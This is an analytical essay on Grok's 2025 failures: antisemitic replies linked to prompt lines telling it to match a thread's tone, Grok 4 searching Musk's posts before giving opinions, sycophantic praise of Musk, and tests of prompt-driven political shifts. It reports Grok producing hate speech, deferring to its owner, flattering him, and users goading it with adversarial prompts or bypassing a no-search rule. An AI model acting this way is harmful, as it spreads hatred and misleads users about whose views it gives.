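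### How a hostile thread becomes a hostile reply

The line on tone explains more than the other two. A language model tends to continue in the style of the text it is given. It learns this in pretraining, because an angry paragraph in a document is usually followed by another angry one. Post-training counteracts this by teaching a chatbot to answer a furious user calmly and to decline to join in with a racist one.

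An instruction to reflect the tone of the post removes much of that protection, because the model's tendency to follow its system prompt and its tendency to continue a pattern now both lead it to match the post. This is harmless under a cheerful post about gardening, but under a neo-Nazi's post it leads the model to reply in a neo-Nazi's tone.

The third line probably added to this. It told the bot to be engaging and not to repeat what the post had said, and another restored instruction told it to "avoid stating the obvious", so a bland paraphrase would have broken its instructions. If a thread is already extreme, the easiest way to match its tone and still add something new is to go further. xAI doesn't give this exact explanation, but it does say that the lines led the bot to put engagement above its "core values".

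Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread it is supposed to match. In the Steinberg case, users asked Grok what it had meant by the surname remark, so the thread now included its own antisemitic phrase, and Grok repeated that phrase in its answer about Hitler. Each exchange made another bad reply more likely, and users could draw out more of them by continuing to ask.

Unlike the May edit, which put South Africa into replies about baseball and kittens, the July instruction affected Grok's replies differently depending on the post, and most users could have had an ordinary exchange with Grok that day. This dependence would also explain why the private app seemed unaffected, since a private conversation has no thread of strangers' posts to imitate.

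Tone matching can't explain all of the replies, though. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some contained Nazi references that no one had asked for. Some of these might have been answers to neutral questions in vile threads, where Grok matched the tone of the whole thread. The others need another explanation, perhaps the line about giving offence.

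### Was it the published line?

Before xAI's statement, most people who looked for a cause blamed the prompt lines that the company had published. In *Grok 4*, Willison (2025) said his best guess at the root of the problem was the two lines on media bias and politically incorrect claims. That was a reasonable guess on 10 July because those lines were the only new instructions anyone could see. The restored text had never appeared in xAI's public files.

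Read literally, the published line doesn't permit praise of Hitler, because it allows politically incorrect claims only if they are well substantiated. But a model also learns what kind of text a phrase usually appears in. On the internet, "politically incorrect" often introduces a racist joke, and it is the name of a notorious far-right board on the forum 4chan. These associations may have influenced Grok's posts more than the condition about evidence did. Alex Mahadevan told Czopek that if you "turn the dial for politically incorrect", a flood of such posts will follow.

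The line was in force for about 31 hours before the code update, and Grok's replies from that period are the best evidence that it wasn't harmless. On 7 July the bot defended its complaints about "anti-white tropes" in films, and MobileSyrup (2025) found it repeating the old claim that Jews control Hollywood and use it for subversion. The restored instructions can't have caused these replies. Users also noticed a more ordinary shift to the right. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports an answer that called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. New York Times tests later confirmed that July's prompts shifted Grok's political answers.

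The new lines may not explain Grok's Hollywood answer. According to The Verge, its reply that Jewish executives' dominance of the big studios led to "progressive ideologies" in films came before the lines appeared in the public file. xAI may have put the lines into service before publishing them, or the improvement Musk announced on 4 July may have included another change that nobody outside xAI has seen. Grok might also have given the same answer without any change, since the user had asked a leading question about whether a particular group was responsible. Its replies that weekend were already blunt and did not consistently favour Musk. Some attributed the deaths in Texas partly to cuts by Trump and Musk, with the words "facts over feelings".

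Put together, the periods look like this:

| Period (Pacific time) | Published line | Restored instructions | Reported replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 July to 6 July, 4 p.m. | Not in the public file | No | A stereotype about Jewish studio executives; blame for Musk over the floods |
| 6 July, 4 p.m. to 7 July, 11 p.m. | Yes | No | More claims about Jews and Hollywood |
| 7 July, 11 p.m. to 8 July, 3:13 p.m. | Yes | Yes | Praise of Hitler, "MechaHitler", abuse of politicians |
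| From mid-July | Yes, perhaps reworded | No | No known repeat |

The jump comes in the third row, when the restored instructions were added. This suggests that they contributed something the published line did not. The table can't show whether they would have been enough by themselves, because no row has them without the published line. Both were in place throughout the outbreak and were removed within hours of each other, so timing can't separate their effects.

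The word "deprecated" suggests that xAI had presumably used these instructions before, yet no similar episode is on record from before July. The old text may therefore have produced the July posts only in combination with the published line, a newer model, or the ugly arguments over the Texas floods. This is an inference, since xAI hasn't said when it used the instructions or whether it ever used all eleven together.

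xAI's ablations could settle the question, but it has released no results from them. The statement doesn't say how many threads it tried, how often the bad replies came back or whether the published line was in the prompt at the time. If it was, the tests show that removing the restored lines stopped the behaviour, and leave open whether removing the published line would have stopped it too.

xAI also had a reason to prefer its explanation, since an accident in old code is less embarrassing than a policy it had adopted publicly two days earlier. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls the explanation a flimsy excuse and traces the episode to Musk's efforts to give the model his politics. This criticism has some merit, as someone at xAI did write "maximally based". But a motive to blame the old instructions isn't evidence that xAI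 was wrong to blame them, and the mechanism it describes fits the threads well.

### When the line came back

xAI later restored the permission to be politically incorrect, which makes a rough natural experiment. If the line had been enough to cause the outbreak, its return should have caused another. No similar wave of posts seems to have followed.

The sources disagree about when the line returned. According to The Decoder's summary of the New York Times chronology, xAI restored it on 15 July. Field wrote that day, in *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*, that xAI had re-added it "in recent days". The Decoder's article on the apology already quotes the line from the updated prompts, with a stricter condition that claims have "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims".

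Most of the disagreement probably comes from mixing up two products. *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), a copy of the new model's chat prompt, has the stricter version. According to another article in The Decoder, xAI had removed such permissions from Grok 3, the model behind the July posts, while Grok 4's prompt contained one. The New York Times was following the public bot. xAI therefore most likely removed the line from the bot's prompt on 8 July, had included it in Grok 4's chat prompt by 13 July, and restored it to the bot's prompt on 15 July.

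Accounts of the public file changes on 15 July don't quite confirm this. Willison (2025) describes two additions from that day's commits (recorded edits to the files). One told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis and not on Musk's stated beliefs, and the other addressed Grok 4 giving its surname as Hitler. He doesn't mention that the permission returned. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* quotes the permission from the files after the update, but attributes it to Grok 4. The quotation stops at "well substantiated", which could be the original wording or the first half of the stricter one. The date for the bot therefore rests mainly on the New York Times.

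Whichever date is right, the experiment has several weaknesses. By the time the line returned, xAI had:

- removed the restored instructions;
- started to block hate speech before Grok posted;
- launched a new model;
- told Grok that it could ignore demands for a partisan answer to a political question.

Any of these might have prevented a second outbreak, even if the line helped cause the first. If for some of that time the line appeared only in the Grok 4 chat prompt, the test is even weaker, because that product doesn't reply in public threads. "No known repeat" means nobody reported one, and scattered bad replies could have gone unnoticed after news coverage faded.

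The result is still evidence against the simplest theory, that one sentence about political incorrectness by itself made Grok praise Hitler. It is much weaker evidence on whether the sentence made Grok's posts worse. xAI's decision to restore the sentence so soon also suggests that the company didn't think it was to blame, or wanted it enough to take the risk.

### Was Grok "too compliant"?

Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". Many of the posts fit this explanation. Neo-Nazis had asked for Nazi material, trolls had asked for rape stories, and a Polish user had asked for a gangster film.

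The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* objects that some posts appeared without clear prompting. A more basic problem with blaming users is that they had been baiting chatbots for years. In 2016 they got Microsoft's bot Tay to praise Hitler less than 24 hours after its launch on Twitter. Grok had plenty of hostile users in June too, so their behaviour alone can't explain why it praised Hitler on 8 July.

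Something must have made Grok more compliant that week, and an instruction to match the user's tone would have done so. If that was the cause, Musk's explanation and xAI's later one are largely the same, except that Musk didn't say who wrote the instruction. The published line explains the compliance less well, because it encourages Grok to make certain claims, not to go along with the user.

### Bicking's objection

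In a comment that Willison added to his post, the programmer Ian Bicking called it "very credulous" to blame Grok's behaviour on a system prompt update, arguing that a small prompt edit can't push other models into racism, Nazism and rape fantasies. Even if the edit did unlock the behaviour, he said, that would suggest xAI had a much looser approach to safety than other companies.

The strongest argument against blaming weak post-training is the timing. The bot had been answering the public for months and, as far as anyone knows, its weights didn't change between Monday and Tuesday, so they don't explain the sudden change in its behavior, whereas a prompt edit does. xAI also says no other service using its models was affected. If the weights alone had been responsible, API customers should have seen something similar, though a failure in a private conversation is much less likely to become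 news.

Bicking also didn't test the claim about other models. A test would require giving them the restored instructions and the same threads, with the same people goading them on. ChatGPT and Claude don't normally post hundreds of thousands of public replies a day among far-right accounts, so people might never notice a failure as rare as one in 10,000.

This reply answers the first half of the objection better than the second. The prompt can trigger the bad output while post-training determines how harmful that output is. A model with firmer training might have responded to the same eleven instructions with rudeness or bad jokes and still have refused to recommend a genocide. None of the three lines xAI blames mentions Jews or Hitler. That material came from the threads and from what the model had learned, and post-training should have kept it out of the answers.

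This has some expert support, though none of it comes from inside knowledge of Grok's training. Patrick Hall told NPR that he wasn't surprised, because chatbots first learn from unfiltered online text, and he thought the changes had encouraged Grok to reproduce the toxic part of it. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that xAI had quietly started running the bot on Grok 4 early. In *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, Ringer said that a proper fix would probably require retraining and that filters and prompt edits were "Band-Aids". If xAI did launch Grok 4 early, the argument from timing would fail, because the weights would have changed as well. But xAI denied in its statement that the model was the cause, and there is no public evidence of a switch that week.

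Musk's own comments are the strongest evidence that the weights mattered. On 12 July, the same day xAI called the fault "independent of the underlying language model", he wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to keep Grok from being either far too "woke" or MechaHitler. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces the post. In it, Musk said he had spent several hours trying to fix this through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", and the next foundation model should be much better. He was promoting that model, and by "garbage" he may well have meant left-wing text as much as Nazi text. Even so, although xAI could delete the eleven instructions quickly, Musk was saying that the remaining problem needed a new model.

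## Why did Grok 4 look up Elon Musk's opinions?

xAI launched Grok 4 on the night of 9 July, a day after it had to disable the public bot, and users soon found a different problem. On contested subjects, the new model sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before it answered.

Grok 4 is a reasoning model, which generates working notes and can run searches before it writes a reply. Users could see it looking up Musk's opinions because the Grok app displays a version of these notes, called a reasoning trace.

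### One question, several answers

Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, was the first to document the searches. He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer. Gizmodo reports that Howard's video showed the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views", and that Grok went through 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages before it replied "Israel". MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that 54 of the 64 sources concerned Musk, so at least 25 of the web pages must have been about him.

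Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes buying a subscription, asking the same question and seeing the same behaviour on the first attempt. The trace went through these steps:

1. Grok noted that it had no personal opinions, that the question was controversial and that a search might help.
2. It searched the web for Musk's stance on the conflict.
3. It searched X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)". The first term limits the results to posts from Musk's own account.
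4. It noted that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", and that it was checking whether his views would "guide the answer".
5. It answered "Israel".

The question hadn't mentioned Musk. But another run of the same question can go a different way, and Willison collected examples that did.

| Who asked | Wording | What Grok looked up | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard | "Who do you support", one word | 29 posts by Musk, 35 web pages | Israel |
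| Willison | The same | Musk's stance: 19 posts, 10 web pages | Israel |
| Another X user | The same | Grok's own earlier statements: 40 web pages | Palestine |
| Willison | "Who should one support", one word | Three web searches, two searches of X | A long reply with a comparison table |

The run in which Grok answered "Palestine" is the most useful for working out the cause. Grok first looked for posts by its own account, found none on the subject, and then searched the web for "Grok AI stance on Israel Palestine conflict". It was looking for an existing opinion it could report as its own, and Musk's account was only one of the places it looked.

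The traces don't prove that Musk's posts determined the answer. xAI's software did run the searches, but the model generated the comments around them, and those comments may not reflect how it reached its answer. In the long reply to Willison's reworded question, a column headed "Balanced/Substantiated Reality" mostly favoured Israel, and Willison doesn't mention any search for Musk's views in that run. So Grok 4 might well have said "Israel" without reading any of Musk's posts.

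Users saw similar searches on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but a question about the best type of mango didn't trigger one, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports that Grok answered "Should we colonize Mars?" by reading Musk's latest posts and giving his opinion as its main answer. It also reports that, when asked about the New York mayoral election, Grok found that Musk's recent posts didn't mention the race, and then noted that Democratic candidate Zohran Mamdani's plan for a $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision". Grok didn't cite Musk in most of AFP's tests, and nobody seems to have published an overall rate.

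### A search that no instruction required

AI engineer Tim Kellogg doubted that a hidden line in the prompt was the cause, though the February and May edits had made that the obvious explanation. He said that earlier oddities had come from prompt changes but that this one "seems baked into the core of Grok" (SFist, 2025).

The prompt supports Kellogg, since it doesn't mention Musk. Grok recited it when Willison asked, and he posted the copy on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as simonw (2025). He also asked for the search tool's instructions, which didn't mention Musk either. A recited prompt is imperfect evidence, as the May episode showed, and a commenter pointed out that this one lacked the tool specifications. But *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025*, the fuller copy from a few days later, includes them and doesn't mention Musk. Neither copy covers Grok 4 Heavy, a costlier version that did not disclose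 its prompt, according to Willison (2025).

Willison's best guess was that Grok "knows" that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so its reasoning often turns to what Musk thinks when a user asks for its opinion. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a trace that nearly states this: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered." In Daily Herald's *Musk’s latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul’s views before answering questions*, Talia Ringer similarly suggested that the model interprets "Who do you support?" as a question about whom xAI's leadership supports.

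xAI confirmed most of this on 15 July. The company said that when a user asks "What do you think?", the model reasons that an AI has no opinion. Because it knows that it is xAI's model, it then looks for what xAI or Musk may have said, "to align itself with the company".

An accident fits the evidence better than a secret order to follow Musk. Such an order doesn't explain why Grok looked for its own past statements, or why small changes in wording mattered so much. However, xAI published no data to support the accident explanation, which is more comfortable for the company than a policy of deferring to its owner. xAI could also have trained the deference into the model on purpose, but there is no evidence that it did.

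The Mars question doesn't quite fit this explanation, because it asks what "we" should do, not what Grok thinks. Musk is probably the best-known advocate of settling Mars, so any chatbot might reasonably look up his posts to answer it. Some of the searches may have happened because Musk is prominent on the topic, not because his company built Grok.

### How training, identity and search combined

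In May, xAI could end the South Africa replies by deleting the new text. In July there was no such text to delete, because the searches for Musk came from several parts of the system working together:

- Training had given the model the knowledge that Musk owns xAI, the habit of saying that an AI has no opinions, and the habit of searching when it lacks an answer.
- The system prompt opened with "You are Grok 4 built by xAI", which gave the model an identity to reason from.
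- The search tool could pull up one person's posts on one subject within seconds.

Each part is harmless by itself, and the behaviour probably needed all of them. Without search, Grok could only have drawn on its training data for Musk's views. A model that didn't connect itself with xAI would have had no special reason to pick Musk. And a model with firmer training on political questions might have answered only that it had no opinion.

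Other lines in the prompt may also have led Grok to look up Musk's opinions, though xAI didn't write them with Musk in mind. xAI told Grok to answer controversial queries by searching for sources from all "parties/stakeholders", and Grok cited this guideline just before it began searching in the trace that ended in "Palestine". Grok was also told to assume that the media's subjective viewpoints were biased, which may have made Musk's posts seem a better source than a newspaper. A third line encouraged "deeper and wider searches" of what particular users had posted on X. Removing the lines one at a time and asking the same question many times would test their effects, but no such test has appeared.

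If Grok takes its answer on Israel from Musk's account, it has a stable habit of deferring to Musk but no stable judgment about Israel, which matters for what counts as Grok's values. If Musk posted a different view, Grok's answer could change without anyone editing the prompt or retraining the model.

### The July fix

xAI's main remedy was a line saying that responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the "stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". If a user asked about such preferences, Grok was to give its "own reasoned perspective". The company announced the change on 15 July, but *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of how users regard system prompts, traces the line to an edit of the X bot's prompt on 12 July. In the same edit, xAI told the bot never to "parrot the crap from context", presumably with the hateful threads of 8 July in mind.

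A second line dealt with Grok's surname. Grok 4 doesn't have one, so when users asked what it was, the model searched the web and found the viral meme about the bot calling itself "MechaHitler". The 8 July posts therefore affected a new model with a different prompt, days after xAI had removed the instructions it blamed for them.

xAI now told Grok that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" for questions about its own "identity, behavior, or preferences". Grok was to rely on what it already knew about itself and avoid searching. Willison (2025) notes that xAI later added "even when asked", which suggests that users had been bypassing the rule by asking Grok to search.

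xAI put the two lines in separate files. The copy of the Grok 4 chat prompt labelled 13 July has the line on identity but not the one on independent analysis. If the label is right, the identity line was the first to reach the product in which Howard and Willison had seen the searches. It could have been enough to stop the searches there, because "Who do you support?" is a question about Grok's preferences, and the line instructs the model not to search for those. The same copy also lets Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer or a particular format, which would cover a demand for a one-word answer about Israel.

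xAI seems to have regarded the prompt lines as temporary. The Decoder found a developer's comment in the prompt files, which it reported on 13 July, saying that taking preferences from the public statements of Musk and other developers was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". The comment added that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

No published test shows whether the fix worked. Willison added xAI's announcement to his post but doesn't report asking the question again, and The Decoder's headline relies on xAI's statement. A few reruns wouldn't have settled the question, because Grok hadn't always searched for Musk's views before the fix. If it had done so in 30% of runs, for example, three runs in a row would include no such search about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34) even if nothing had changed. A larger test could have detected an improvement, but not which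 of the several new prompt lines caused it.

### November: fitter than LeBron James

Four months later, the public bot started to praise Musk himself. The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* (20 November 2025) collected replies in which Grok called Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, funnier than Jerry Seinfeld and better at resurrection than Jesus. In others, Grok claimed he would beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match by "deploying gadgets". The Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI tells users he is fitter than LeBron James* adds that Grok ranked him above Leonardo da Vinci for intelligence. Many of these posts soon disappeared.

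Musk wrote that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me". Adversarial prompting means wording a request to draw out an answer the developer didn't intend. Some users were plainly doing this, since they got Grok to say that Musk would be the best at drinking urine. But MobileSyrup (2025) points to a user who asked about "the single greatest person in history" without mentioning Musk. Grok still chose him, which adversarial prompting can't easily explain.

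The prompt doesn't explain the praise either. The Verge checked xAI's published files and found that the company had updated them three days earlier. The additions included a ban on "snarky one-liners" and another instruction not to base answers on beliefs stated by Musk, by xAI or in earlier Grok posts. This is close to the July instruction, and Grok could follow it and still call Musk fitter than James, as it did in November, because it covers Musk's own opinions rather than opinions about him. The instruction may even have encouraged the praise by putting his name before every question, much as the May edit did with South Africa. That is speculation, and the July version also included his name without any known increase in flattery.

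A new model could also be the cause. xAI (2025) says that it quietly moved a growing share of traffic on X and in its apps to early builds of Grok 4.1 between 1 and 14 November. It officially launched the model on 17 November, the day of the prompt update, so the timing can't be used to separate the effects of the two changes. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) also reports a rise in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The test pairs a factual question with a suggested wrong answer, such as that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen. Grok 4 went along with the suggestion 7% of the time, and the two versions of Grok 4.1 did so 19% and 23% of the time.

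This gives Musk's explanation some support, because a more sycophantic model is easier to lead into absurd praise. But the test doesn't measure praise of Musk, and a user who asks who the greatest person in history is hasn't suggested Musk.

Grok's assigned identity may again have contributed. In one experiment in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers gave models the identity of a particular company's chatbot. The models favoured whichever company they were assigned to by a wide margin. Their ratings of chief executives shifted the same way, significantly in three of four comparisons. A model with "built by xAI" in its context might therefore rate Musk more highly than it otherwise would. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems also play down their creators' controversies.

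But identity can't be the whole explanation, because the private chatbot is also xAI's Grok. When The Verge's reporter asked it to compare the two men, it answered that James "has a significantly better physique". Something specific to the public bot must have mattered, such as its prompt, the threads, its search results or the model version. Once the first replies had gone viral, its searches may also have turned up its own praise. xAI hasn't given an explanation that settles the matter.

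The line xAI added in July was probably a reasonable way to suppress a habit that came from training. But xAI could write it only after users had found the habit, and it covered little else. Nobody at the company seems to have expected that Grok would rank Musk above Leonardo even when instructed to ignore Musk's opinions.

The Independent reports that after Musk's post, Grok rated his intelligence slightly more modestly, as "among the top 10 minds in history". According to Moore, by Friday 21 November it had stopped replying to questions that compared Musk with other people. If xAI caused this, it handled the problem much as it had handled the death penalty question in February, by blocking the answer.

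## How much did xAI's approved prompt edits shift Grok's political answers?

*How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, published by the New York Times on 2 September 2025, tested whether edits to the prompt had shifted Grok's political answers. It found that between May and 11 July the answers moved right on more than half of the questions and left on about a third. Most people who used Grok in 2025 probably asked ordinary questions and never saw it praise Hitler or rank Musk above Leonardo. Few of them would have noticed if an edit had moved the answers slightly to the right.

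### The design of the test

The reporters used 41 political questions from NORC at the University of Chicago, a research organisation that runs national surveys. According to The Decoder, they asked the model these questions through the API, attaching each of the bot's old prompts in turn. If nothing else changed, any difference between the May and July answers should come from the wording of the prompt.

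Grok's answers vary between runs, so the number of repetitions matters. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that the newspaper asked Grok the questions repeatedly, and WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) puts the total number of answers in the thousands. Neither gives the number of runs per question or the rule for scoring an answer as left or right. If the total was 2,000 and the reporters tested about six versions, each question got roughly eight answers per version, which is enough to detect a reversal, but a slight shift could easily be due to chance.

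### More than half moved right, and a third moved left

By 11 July, the updates had pushed Grok to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government or the economy, according to the newspaper's summary, quoted by FlowingData. Its answers to about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, "had moved to the left". Of the 41 answers, at least 21 had therefore moved right and about 14 had moved left, leaving at most about six unchanged.

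The Decoder reports the second result differently, saying that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, whereas the newspaper reports that its answers moved left. The newspaper's quoted sentence is the better evidence, and heise online also reports that the social answers became more left-wing. Both accounts can be true if the answers started on the left and moved further left.

These shares show how many questions moved but not how far. Since almost every question moved, the reporters probably counted fairly small changes, and 14 large moves to the left could outweigh 21 slight moves to the right. The count is also fairly weak evidence of a general push to the right, because if 35 questions moved and each was equally likely to go either way, at least 21 would go right about 16% of the time.

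The split by subject is harder to attribute to chance, because there is no reason to expect random variation to move economic answers one way and social answers the other. heise online also reports that the gap between subject areas grew over the period, so a single average score for Grok's politics would have hidden much of the change.

### The prompts and three of the questions

The table sets the main versions beside some of the answers that the newspaper reported, and beside Musk's complaints where there were any.

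| Version | Main wording | Example answer | Musk's complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Be "extremely skeptical"; keep to "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality" | Political violence: no answer "without neutral statistics" | None known |
| 6 July | Assume media viewpoints are biased; make "politically incorrect" claims if well substantiated | Political violence: the left is "associated with more violent incidents" | 17 June: "parroting legacy media" |
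| 8 July | "Politically incorrect" line deleted | Genders: "potentially infinite" | None about this subject |
| 11 July | Do not "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media" | Genders: two; greatest threat to the West: low fertility rates | 10 July: "idiotic response" |
| 15 July | Permission for "politically incorrect" claims restored | None reported | None known |

The May version isn't a neutral starting point because it includes the line about mainstream authority, so the test measures how much further the July edits went. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, as calling the July wording more aggressive than the earlier wording.

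The 8 July deletion of the "politically incorrect" line is the most useful change in the table because, as far as the public file shows, xAI changed nothing else, which makes it close to an ablation test. heise online reports that the first update after the Hitler posts moved Grok's answers sharply to the left, and that this shift reversed within days. The line therefore probably affected Grok's ordinary political answers, whatever part it played in the Hitler posts.

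If The Decoder's chronology is right, the line permitting Grok to be politically incorrect can't explain the result for 11 July, because it was missing from the bot's prompt from 8 to 15 July. The rightward shift sped up in the middle of that week, and more than half of the answers on 11 July were to the right of May's. The remaining possible explanations are the instructions to be more independent and to distrust the media, or a change in the model.

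**Political violence.** Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence, but cautioned that definitions vary and that biased reporting may skew perceptions. On 17 June Musk called this answer "objectively false" and added, "Working on it." Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to 'Fix' Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* (2025) reproduces the exchange. When another user asked Grok whether it agreed with Musk, it said it did not fully agree and cited 267 right-wing incidents with 91 deaths, compared with 66 left-wing incidents with 19 deaths.

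The July prompt came 19 days later. With it attached, the model told the New York Times that "data and analysis" linked the left to more violent incidents, the opposite of what the bot had said in June. The new lines don't mention violence, Democrats or Republicans. The model seems to have inferred which answer fitted their general remarks about media bias and political incorrectness. The May edit about South Africa, by contrast, put a subject into Grok's replies without consistently changing its conclusion.

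On 8 July, Grok said the number of genders was "potentially infinite". By 11 July, it was calling that idea "subjective fluff" and saying that science recognises only two. Musk isn't known to have complained about this question. Most of Grok's answers to social questions moved the other way, so this change isn't typical of the group.

On 10 July, a user asked Grok about the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Grok named "societal polarization fueled by misinformation and disinformation" and cited the World Economic Forum's annual risk report, among other sources. "Sorry for this idiotic response," Musk wrote. "Will fix in the morning." Latin Times (2025) includes both posts. WBUR reported that Grok's answer the next day was "low fertility rates".

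Musk has long warned about falling birthrates. The Daily Beast's *Musk Is Already Raging at His ‘Idiotic’ New-and-Improved AI Chatbot* (2025) points out that he has also named Democratic state judges and empathy as the greatest threat to the West, so Grok could have repeated any of several answers from him. The timing fits a prompt edit closely, because xAI added the new instructions the morning after the complaint. The known instruction to distrust secondary sources could explain why Grok dropped the World Economic Forum's view, but not why it replaced that view with fertility.

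The other half may have come from Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's opinions, since The Daily Beast says the first answer came from that model, and xAI didn't add a prompt line against this until 12 July. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) says a July update told Grok to give extra weight to Musk's posts, which would explain the answer, but the copies of Grok 4's chat prompt from that week have no such line. Chance is also possible, since a question this open has dozens of defensible answers and a model might give several of them in ten runs under the same prompt.

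### Why did the social answers move left?

The newspaper took the third of answers that shifted left as a sign that Musk has little control over Grok through its instructions. eWeek quotes the newspaper's interview with Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, who said that Musk wants to control Grok, but "every day you see Grok completions that are critical of Elon and his positions".

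Limited control would explain why answers didn't change, but not why they moved left while xAI was trying to push them right. In the prompts, xAI told Grok to be sceptical, to think independently and not to trust established institutions. One possible explanation for the leftward shift is that these instructions weren't conservative in content. In American politics, distrust of authority sounds right-wing when applied to taxes and regulation, but on abortion it can sound like a case for leaving the decision to the individual. A model that interpreted the instructions this way would become more libertarian, which would appear on a left-right scale as a move right on the economy and left on abortion.

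This guess explains the answers about discrimination less well, because libertarians often oppose laws against private discrimination. Scoring the same answers on two axes, as the Political Compass does, could test it. If the test covered more than one model, a simpler explanation would be that a newer model answered social questions differently.

### Unprompted Grok

The newspaper also put the 41 questions to what it called "Unprompted Grok", the version that xAI sells to businesses without the public bot's instructions. The Decoder reports that its answers were much more neutral and similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

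The comparison separates the prompt from the training better than the comparison between May and July does. If both versions run on the same weights, the effect of the prompt is

lean(public prompt; weights) − lean(no prompt; weights)

and the second term is the model's default lean. A large gap means that the prompt is responsible for most of the public bot's slant. The Decoder concludes that the slant came from deliberate editorial choices for the audience on X, and on the economic questions that seems right. xAI evidently hadn't trained the July positions into the model so deeply that they appeared without the prompt.

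None of the accounts gives the size of the gap, so we can't tell from them how much of the lean the prompt caused. "Neutral" also may not mean centrist here. According to eWeek, the New York Times noted that most studies find ChatGPT and Gemini left of centre. If Unprompted Grok resembled them, it probably leaned somewhat left by default, and the public prompt moved it across the middle or at least towards it.

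The comparison also can't rule out an effect from training, because unprompted Grok has already been through post-training, which may have moved its politics left or right. Business customers can write their own system prompts, so people using products built on the API may get answers that lean differently again.

### Was it the same model?

Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 as xAI's main model on 9 July, between the 6 July and 11 July prompts. This is the biggest problem for the claim that the prompt edits changed Grok's answers, though how much it matters depends on which model the reporters used. None of the published summaries includes the model's name.

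If they used a single model for every version, the differences between versions come from the prompts and from chance. The scores might then not match what users of X saw at the time, because the live bot may have switched models halfway through. If instead they paired each prompt with the model of its day, the scores are closer to the live bot's, but the total shift has two parts:

- lean(July prompt; July weights) − lean(May prompt; July weights), which is the effect of the edit;
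- lean(May prompt; July weights) − lean(May prompt; May weights), which is the effect of the new model.

If the newspaper tested two models, the change of model could account for much of the jump between 8 and 11 July, and for the leftward move on social issues. Its description of its method, applying old prompts through the API, fits a single model somewhat better, which would rule out this effect. The result for the question about violence is also more reliable than the later ones, because the May and early July prompts both predate Grok 4's launch.

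There is good evidence that changing the prompt alone can measurably change Grok's answers. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, kept the model fixed at Grok 4 and compared xAI's published prompt with a copy they had edited to give Grok a conservative Christian worldview. They asked broad questions about politics, society and religion many times under each prompt, converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the averages for the two prompts. To find out how large a difference chance would produce, they repeatedly shuffled the answers between the two groups and compared the averages again.

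The method flagged all 37 pairs with different prompts and none of the 13 with identical prompts. It doesn't measure the direction of a change, and Kröger and Barkett warn that even a typo in a prompt can trigger it. Their edit was also much blunter than anything in xAI's public files. Still, the result shows that a tester who repeats questions often enough can distinguish the effect of a changed Grok prompt from ordinary variation. The New York Times also needed repeated questions, as well as a way to score answers as left or right.

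It may no longer be possible to repeat the newspaper's test exactly. Timoneda (2026) notes in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that Grok 3 can't be queried any more. He could compare it with a later release only because he had saved its conversations from February 2026.

### No thread and no search results

The question about political violence shows how much the missing threads and search results can matter. In the test, the 16 May prompt produced a refusal to answer "without neutral statistics", but on X in June, the bot answered and cited statistics. Its instructions about the media probably hadn't changed in between, since Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the July edit as replacing the May wording.

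The most likely reason for the difference is that the live bot had search results. It mentioned Reuters and the US Government Accountability Office in its first answer, and an academic study and a think tank's data in its second. Without such material, the same sceptical prompt gave the model a reason not to answer. The test therefore probably understates how often the May bot contradicted Musk on matters of fact. It may also overstate how far the July prompt moved the live bot, which could still have found those figures by searching. But it could instead understate that shift, because a bot told to assume media bias may give less weight to the reports that contain the figures.

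Search matters less for questions of opinion, so the API test is probably a fair approximation for them. Grok can say whether taxes are too high without consulting a Government Accountability Office report, though an angry thread might still influence its answer.

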